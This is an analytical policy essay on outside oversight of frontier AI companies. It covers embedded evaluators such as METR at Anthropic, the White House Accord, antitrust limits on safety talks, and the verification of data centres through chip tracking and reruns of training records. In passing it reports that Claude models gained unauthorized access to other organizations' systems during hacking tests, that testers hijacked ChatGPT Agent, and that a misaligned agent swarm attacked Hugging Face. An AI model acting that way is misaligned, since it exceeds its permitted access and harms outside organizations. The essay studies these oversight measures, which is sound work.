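In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made embedded evaluators the first step of a plan to slow the industry. One reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that he feared a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's machinery within 6 to 12 months.

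In the first step, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this step alone and called on governments to require it of other companies. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, which would require states to inspect one another. The steps can overlap, but the later ones need some form of verification, which the first is meant to provide within companies.

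Altman replied within about a day that OpenAI would do the same and would share more soon (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). A quick promise to match a rival is what one would expect in an assurance game, but it commits OpenAI to little until someone sets out the terms of access. In October, METR announced the results of a narrower exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

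Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace and company equipment, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings, but can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information and decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

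A company that wanted to hide a breach could label the evidence a trade secret. To guard against this, both sides could agree in advance on an independent referee, who would decide disputed redactions without showing the material to anyone else.

### What METR's reviews established

The clearest evidence about outside review predates the new access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight.

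Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that occurs across many situations, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment the company knows about.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which an outsider with only the public report could not have discovered.

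A reassurance that depends on models' limited capabilities stops holding as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues also lacked confidence that their methods would detect a higher risk, which limits how much a "low" verdict can reassure a reader. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the review would report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" verdict would then reduce the reader's estimate from 10% to 6.6%. If the review missed a high risk 10% of the time instead, the same verdict would reduce it to 1.2%.

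Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it and, to its credit, did neither. But as long as a veto exists, readers cannot know whether other reviews have been blocked. The October 15 terms are better in this respect.

METR (2026) had also found faults in an earlier report, Anthropic's February case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence anyway. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone.

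Preparing for an inspection can uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The company found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered a set the search had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no other case as serious.

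Six evaluators cannot read 481 million transcripts. If each of the four incidents occupied one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Evaluators therefore need to run their own searches over the full records and check that the records are complete. The evaluators need checking too, because all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside evaluation partner.

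### How much the evaluator should publish

A one-word verdict works less well for a judgment about risk than for a rule about dates or settings, as METR's next assessment showed. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though about 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

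The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust.

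On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording matched the central estimate but did not show how close it was to 2, and an evaluator allowed to publish only "below 2" would have left out the same information.

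Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' current safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Published evidence would let companies copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately. It would also let outside scientists judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

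The race model gives a reason for caution, because an estimate that a rival's progress has doubled in speed can lead teams to take larger risks. A reasonable compromise would be to publish evidence about safeguards, incidents and misbehaving models, and to send evidence about training methods and speed only to a regulator. Where no regulator has the power to receive the evidence about methods and speed, as in the United States today, much of it stays with the company and its evaluator.

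### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cites supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and Anthropic has made the same comparison. In the United States, federal agencies station examiners at the largest banks to read internal records and question staff. Checking an AI company from the inside involves similar daily work, but the legal position is very different.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
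|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Law | The company's voluntary commitment |
| Who chooses the checker | A government agency | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees | METR takes no payment, but Anthropic supplies free use of its models |
| Who sees the findings | Mainly the bank and its regulators | The public, after redactions |
| Power to force a change | The agency can fine a bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its officers | None |

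Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

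METR's readiness to criticize Anthropic in public weakens the charge that it is too close to the company. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can dismiss METR after a bad report, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR can partly make up for this by publishing its findings, which bank examiners normally can't do because theirs are confidential. But publicity only works if customers, investors or legislators respond to it.

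Legal powers don't guarantee action either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the number at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had seen serious problems, but the Federal Reserve had not forced the bank to fix them in time. An AI regime should therefore set the consequences in advance. For example, a company that had not repaired a serious fault within 30 days would have to suspend the model unless the regulator granted an extension.

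### Who pays and appoints the checker

Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack the models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

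Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, although it thinks pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture earns most of its money elsewhere, but it also sells AI deployment to its clients, so a damning report on Claude could hurt its business.

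In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a market of private regulators. Under their proposal, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show they will achieve them. Every AI company must hire a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods of checking, and can pay for experts whom a government agency would struggle to recruit. The government audits the regulators and withdraws the license of any that fail to achieve the results.

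Licensing alone does not stop a company from choosing the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

A simple model shows why this is especially dangerous in frontier AI. Suppose a private regulator has n clients who pay equal fees. If it reports a breach, that client leaves, and it loses one fee. If it hides the breach, the government finds out with probability r and withdraws its license, so it loses all n fees. Honesty pays only when r × n > 1, or

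r > 1/n.

To deter a regulator with 50 clients from filing false reports by threatening to revoke its license, the government needs to catch just over 2% of them. If the regulator's only clients are the five AI developers that signed the White House Accord, the government needs to catch more than 20%. The threat can't deter a regulator with a single client, because it would lose no more by losing its license than by losing that client. Frontier AI has few companies, so licensing has to come with frequent government checks or large fines for false reports.

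Audits work better when the company doesn't choose the auditor. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in which some plants were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than misalignment, but auditors chosen and paid by the company face the same incentives in both cases. AI companies could be required to pay into a pool, and a public body could assign the evaluators. Insurers could also do the checking, since they would have to pay for an accident.

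Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that evaluators also need suitable expertise and consistent methods. The software around a model can make a weak model outperform a strong one, so two evaluators who test the same model with different software may reach different conclusions.

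### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

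1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that enter outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

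The design addresses the problem of ignored warnings by sending the outside auditor's findings to directors who do not run the models. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that never appoints an auditor, or dismisses one after a critical report, faces no fine under it. No agency is required to check whether companies do either. Each company can decide whether a paid consultant counts as independent. In terms of the two-firm example, the accord may raise p a little if the auditors publish, but L consists only of embarrassment and lost business.

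Other laws might help enforce the promises. American consumer law forbids companies from deceiving customers, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. A company would run a legal risk if it advertised an independent audit that never took place, but much less of one if it quietly appointed a weak auditor.

The accord's measures could still become law. Basu reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Legislators could make the four layers enforceable with little change to their structure. They would have to define independence, set a deadline, require the auditor's report to go to a regulator and attach a penalty.

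### Government tests before release

Government testers avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. Those agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release.

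Such access can lead to quick repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on its user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the system and later attacked the released version. Testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, and about half the time they could take over the computer it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

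CAISI's testers can also draw on the government's classified knowledge of weapons, which a private evaluator may not see. But they need the developer's consent. The framework for pre-release testing that followed in August 2026 is also voluntary, so a developer can legally decline to take part, and a bad result does not by itself let CAISI stop a release. These tests come so late in development that they are best treated as a supplement to embedded evaluators, particularly for weapons.

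### What rivals may tell each other

Competitors who agree to slow down can break antitrust law, which protects customers from companies that stop competing. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices or restrict output, courts condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. The legal risk of safety talks therefore varies widely with what the companies agree to do.

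| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Congress together for a safety law | Low | Courts protect attempts to influence government |
| Publish test methods and incident reports | Low | Everyone can use them, and nobody agrees to compete less |
| Adopt a common safety standard | Moderate | It may help customers, but can also exclude competitors |
| Exchange release dates or training plans | High | Each can adjust its own plans to its rivals' |
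| Agree to delay releases or cap capabilities | Highest | It resembles an agreement to restrict output |

Good intentions are a poor defense for restricting competition. In 1978, a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by engineers before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe and held that only Congress could make an exception on those grounds.

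An embedded evaluator reduces the antitrust risk because each company shows its plans to the evaluator and sees only a verdict on its rivals. But the evaluator must not pass other information between them, because courts can find an illegal agreement among competitors who never met if a common partner coordinated them.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei's essay, Altman's promise to match it and Musk's post that "Dario is right" had appeared within days of each other.

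The subscribers would have a difficult case to make. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 *Twombly* decision, plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. Admitting independent evaluators also does not restrict anyone's output. A public promise to slow down if rivals did the same would carry more legal risk for the companies. Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because antitrust plaintiffs who win recover three times their damages.

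Amodei had asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors hold safety talks. Constantin explained that governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. The European Union has no equivalent because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Its later guidance includes a safe harbor for standards that competitors agree on, but it covers only sustainability standards.

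The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker, and courts can still punish companies that present a cartel as a safety agreement. Guidance is probably enough for standards, testing methods and incident reports, but it does not stop private plaintiffs such as the subscribers from suing. To agree on a slower pace, companies will need protection from Congress. A law that sets the pace would be better, because companies would then not need an agreement with their rivals.

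### Whether coordination protects the leaders

Critics object that the leading companies could use safety rules to keep out competitors, and the cost of checking gives this objection some support. Anthropic plans to spend $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for the illustrative company that earns $20 billion, but 40% for one that earns $500 million. A small developer should pay far less than Anthropic, because most of Anthropic's money will go into building a new field, but part of the cost of an inspection is the same for a company of any size. Fees proportional to revenue would remove much of this disadvantage for small developers.

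The form of a speed limit matters more. Suppose a leader's models score 100 on a capability scale and a follower's score 80. A ceiling of 100 stops the leader and lets the follower catch up. If each company may instead improve by 10% a year, after one year the leader reaches 110 and the follower 88, so the gap grows from 20 points to 22. Leaders have good reason to prefer the percentage limit, and there may be nobody at a private meeting to argue for the follower.

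That is an argument against letting the leading companies write the rules among themselves. It is a weaker argument against outside checks, which restrain the leading companies first because their models are the most capable. A public body that sets the limits could hear from smaller developers and customers, publish its reasons and let the limits expire after a fixed period unless it renews them.

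## Checking data centres across borders

The third step of Amodei's plan, an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, needs evidence that each side can believe without trusting the other's companies, officials or equipment. Evaluators inside American companies can't show the US government what Chinese data centres are doing, or reassure China about what American ones are doing.

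The most promising evidence comes from hardware, because a state can hide a model's files far more easily than the thousands of chips that train it, and only a few factories can make those chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a design that many later proposals build on. Under this design, a host state records what its chips do, and inspectors from a rival state or an international body check a random sample of the chips and the records. Governments also track new chips from the factory so that the host can't stockpile them in secret.

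Shavit dealt mainly with training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, extended the approach to the large-scale use of models and divided the inspectors' job into testing four claims:

1. The host's chips really did the work it declared.
2. That work complied with the agreed rules.
3. The declared data centers did no other large jobs.
4. The host has no undeclared data centers.

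A host that plans a breach will cheat on the claim that inspectors are least able to test. The regime's overall detection probability p is therefore roughly that of its weakest check.

### Declaring, counting and sealing

The host begins by listing every data centre that contains AI chips, with the serial number and owner of each chip. The agreement has to define which chips count. Most proposals leave out personal computers and gaming hardware, which keeps inspectors out of people's homes but also leaves some computing power unmonitored.

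Inspectors then visit the sites and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list. They put tamper-evident seals on the servers, install cameras and watch the exits, so that chips can't leave unnoticed. Watching exits has a precedent in the last years of the Cold War, when American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of each other's missile factories. A host that doesn't want foreigners in its data centres can remove the storage from a sampled server and send the chips to a neutral site. In either place, the inspector confirms the serial number, reads the chip's activity log and looks for damage that suggests tampering.

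Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample to catch a forbidden training run of about 10^25 operations. At the chip speed he assumed, finishing the run in 30 days would take about 1,300 chips. If the world had 10 million such chips, a chip picked at random would have about a 1 in 7,900 chance of belonging to the run. Inspectors would need to sample about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year, to have a 90% chance of finding at least one that had logged the run. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

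The stock of chips is now larger than he assumed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI data to put it at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. At the same chip speed, catching that run would now take about 470 inspectors. A run ten times as large, at the 10^26 operations that the American state laws use as their threshold, would take about 47. Faster chips increase the number of inspectors needed, because a forbidden run then fits on fewer chips. Even so, the inspectors would cost little compared with the data centres they inspect, and the harder part is persuading a rival to let them in.

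The declared list may leave chips out even if every entry is accurate, so inspectors compare it with records the host doesn't control. Production records are the best of these. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If their records show that a state received 1 million chips but it declares 940,000, it has to show that it resold, scrapped or lost the other 60,000.

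Power records provide another check. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts. If the site draws 14, the inspectors should ask what the rest is for. Sensors inside the building can also help test whether a known site is doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list three warning signs: the declared jobs run more slowly than they should, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the pattern of power use doesn't match the jobs.

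Power measurements are still imprecise. If they are accurate to within 5%, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000 in the margin of error. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) records the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip during training, ordinary use and non-AI work. Some recordings include training hidden within declared use, the case inspectors most need to recognise. Laboratory measurements of a chip may not carry over to a data centre, which runs thousands of chips on many jobs at once.

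### Recording the work

Inspectors can't tell from a count of chips what the chips did, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Shavit proposed that each chip's built-in software pause at random moments, about once every ten days, copy the piece of the model in the chip's memory, and compute a hash of the copy. The host keeps the copy and the inspectors receive only the hash, from which they can't reconstruct the model. If they later ask for the copy, the host can't substitute a different one, because its hash wouldn't match. The timing is random because a host that knew when the copy would be made could load a harmless model just beforehand.

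The host also has to keep a training record for each model, containing the data in the order they were used, the settings, and a series of saved versions of the model, known as checkpoints.

This part of the design depends on software inside the chip. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. He also acknowledged that a state with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, so his plan includes physical inspections.

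Later designs move the recorder outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the information that enters or leaves and sends the inspectors only the hashes. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres so that each side can watch what the device does. The host can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the device hashes what it should, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other built.

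The device suits existing data centers because the host doesn't need to replace its chips, but its inventors have not yet tested the design in hardware. It also records only what crosses the boundary, so inspectors would need other evidence about work whose results stay inside. They would also have to make sure the building has no other connection.

### Rerunning a sample

Training is a calculation in which each step starts from the result of the step before. Anyone with suitable hardware can use one checkpoint, the next batches of data and the settings to calculate what the next checkpoint should be. If the result matches the host's record, that stretch of the record is probably true, because different data or a different method would have led to a different checkpoint. The host hands over hashes of the whole record before the inspectors choose which stretches to rerun, so it can't alter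 the record afterward.

Inspectors can therefore test a long training run without repeating all of it. The run of 10^26 operations, for example, uses 30,000 chips for 96 days. If the host saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, the record has about 13,800 stretches, and rerunning 300 of them repeats 2.2% of the work. That is manageable, but it would keep a cluster of 1,000 chips busy for about two months. The host must also store all the checkpoints until the inspectors have finished, which takes 69 petabytes if each checkpoint is 5 terabytes.

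Inspectors can check the use of a model in a similar way. A model given the same request, settings and random numbers should give the same answer, so inspectors can rerun a sample of logged requests on the declared model and compare its answers with the logged ones. If a different model produced the logged answers, many will not match. This check matters for regulating deployers because a state could train a model legally and then run it without the agreed safeguards.

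The host won't hand its most valuable models to a rival's inspectors, so the rerun takes place on what Shavit called a trusted cluster, a small group of chips with no outside connection. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and guard the chips, while the host controls everything that leaves the room. The host loads the real model and data, and the cluster checks them against the hashes the inspectors already hold. It then reruns the chosen stretch and releases only "match" or "no match". It can also run the safety tests that the agreement requires, such as the secret hacking tasks, and release only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues count building such clusters among the problems still to solve.

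Small numerical differences make the comparison harder. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with the 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00, does the same again and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which it rounds up to 1.01. AI chips add billions of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run. During training, each tiny difference feeds into the next step, so two runs gradually diverge even when the operator is honest. When a model answers a question, a tiny difference can change one word, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

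Inspectors can respond by keeping the stretches short and accepting a result that comes close enough. They need a tolerance loose enough to avoid accusing honest hosts, but one that is too loose may let a false record pass.

Removing the differences would be better. Cankaya and colleagues point out that many systems already give identical answers when the chips, the software and the grouping of requests are the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published software that gives identical results even when the grouping changes, apparently with little loss of speed. A host would then have to log these settings along with its work. But an exact rerun needs the same kind of chip that the host used, and the inspecting state may fear that a rival's chip contains hidden functions. Imitating the chip in software avoids that problem, but an expert warned Baker and colleagues that it costs about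 10,000 times as much.

A successful rerun is also weaker evidence than a mathematical proof. Researchers have found ways to fool earlier versions of the method, and Shavit left the search for a provably secure version to others. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes rerunning checkpoints as requiring little computation but giving only statistical guarantees. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger assurance without depending on trusted hardware, but the computation they require is still a serious obstacle. Inspectors have an advantage because the host must commit to its record before it knows which tests they will use, and they can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

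### How many records to draw

Suppose 1% of a host's records are false and inspectors draw 300 at random. Each draw has a 99% chance of missing the false records, so the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

| Share of records that are false | 100 drawn | 300 drawn | 3,000 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | more than 99.9% |
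| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The chance of finding a false record depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the total number, so 300 draws work as well for a billion records as for a million. But when the total is large, even a small share can be a serious breach. If a state has 1 million chips, 1% of its work is the output of 10,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days at the speed assumed in the earlier example. If the state grows to 10 million chips, the same breach is only 0.1% of its work, and inspectors need about 3,000 draws to have the same chance of finding it.

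The calculation also assumes that the inspectors choose at random, that the host can't predict or influence their choice, and that every false record fails its rerun. If a false record fails only half the time, 300 draws work about as well as 150 would, and the chance of catching the host falls to 78%.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the host declared every site. Inspectors have no records to draw from a secret data center, so a larger sample would not help them find work done there. Suppose the regime would catch 95% of breaches at declared sites but only 20% of those at secret ones. A host that knows this will commit any breach at a secret site, so p for the regime is 0.2. In the two-firm example from the beginning, the penalty L would then have to exceed 20, whereas 4.2 would be enough if every site were declared.

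### When a rerun does not match

A mismatch may mean that the host lied, or it may come from a faulty chip, a lost file or rounding. If 0.1% of honest records fail their rerun for such reasons, 300 randomly chosen records from an honest host have a 26% chance of including at least one failure. A regime that treated any mismatch as a breach would therefore accuse an honest state in about one of every four rounds of inspection.

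If the inspectors open a formal case only after two mismatches, the chance of a false accusation drops to about 4%, and the chance of catching a host with 1% false records drops from 95% to 80%. The change is worthwhile because the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate (p − q) rises from 0.69 to 0.77, so a smaller penalty is enough. The inspectors can improve on this by repeating a failed rerun on other machines and drawing more records from the same site and week.

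When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, then demand closer access. If doubts remain, the inspectors can require the host to pause some of its chips, or impose part of the penalty. A refusal to cooperate should count against the host, just as a missing log counts against a company. The agreement should set a deadline for each step, because a forbidden run may take only a few weeks.

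It may also be unclear whether a government broke the rules or a company did so without its knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose making governments and cloud companies report the breaches they find. A government would then share the blame if it didn't report a breach it could reasonably have been expected to notice.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

Nuclear inspectors learned from Iraq how important undeclared sites are. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited the facilities Iraq had declared but missed its secret weapons program. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look beyond declared material.

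The search for hidden AI chips can start with the chips that have no recorded owner. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to a company that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide. But a million chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three days, so an agreement that bans such runs would need far fewer chips to be unaccounted for.

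Satellites can find the largest data centres by their cooling equipment. An automatic classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on identified every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. This is only one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the buildings in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

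The problem will get worse as training becomes more efficient. Today, a hidden site with 10,000 chips needs about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for the same ability falls threefold a year, the site could produce an equally capable model in about 97 days next year and 32 days the year after. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this part of a regime to fail first. They also found that eight detailed proposals for international agreements focused more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

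Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips, with the search for buildings as a backup. If inspectors track all new chips from the factory, a hidden stock can't grow, and its chips will wear out and fall behind newer ones. The search for secret sites then matters most when the agreement begins. But the stock hidden by then could still be large enough for a breach.

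A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might reveal what satellites can't see. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If only 20 know, it is 18%, so small sites are harder to find by this route as well. Assuming independence also overstates these chances, because a government that frightens one employee into silence will probably frighten the rest.

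Baker and colleagues describe ways to improve those odds. Employees could privately read some of their employer's declarations so that they would recognize false statements. They could also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for the host to isolate them. Anonymous channels and rewards would help too. Inspectors could interview staff who don't want to reveal anything and look for contradictions between their accounts. These measures need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff and punishes their families.

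National intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit sources and break into networks without the host's permission. Scher and Thiergart add that only hundreds or thousands of people have the skills to build frontier models or advanced chips, so an agency could notice if many of them disappeared into unexplained jobs.

A state that learns of a secret site this way may be unable to convince anyone else without exposing its source. It can instead tell the inspectors where to look, and what they find can become shared evidence. Something similar happened with Iran, where an opposition group publicly identified the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002 and IAEA inspectors visited it the next year. Tipping off inspectors works only if the treaty lets them visit places that the host never declared.

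### What carries over from nuclear inspection

Many people have proposed an "IAEA for AI", and many others have rejected the comparison. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, asks which of the IAEA's 24 tools for evaluating states would work for AI, without taking a side on whether to create such an agency. Three of these tools show how much the answers vary.

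| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database of news, scientific papers, images and other public material | A public database on models, companies, data centers and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state must declare | Company reports on incidents, outside audits and tests | Medium |
| A complete inventory of nuclear material at each site | A confidential inventory of the hardware in each data center | Low |

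The database rates highest because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Epoch AI has already done part of the work by cataloging large data centers from permits, company documents and satellite images, though those sites hold only 15% of the world's frontier chips. Voluntary reports depend on companies' goodwill, but AI developers already publish some safety information about new models.

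Inventories get a low rating because no international body has the power to demand the lists, even though counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium. Scher and Thiergart rate the same step as highly feasible within a year because they assume that governments badly want an agreement. The two ratings are compatible, and they suggest that counting will be simple once states have agreed to it.

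Inspectors can't use the IAEA's tools for measuring radiation to check data centres. Nuclear inspectors can swab surfaces for traces of enriched uranium, but a stolen AI chip gives off nothing distinctive and looks like other computer equipment. A data centre can also switch from permitted to forbidden work by loading different code. A state can copy a finished model as often as it likes, so inspectors can't account for models the way they account for uranium.

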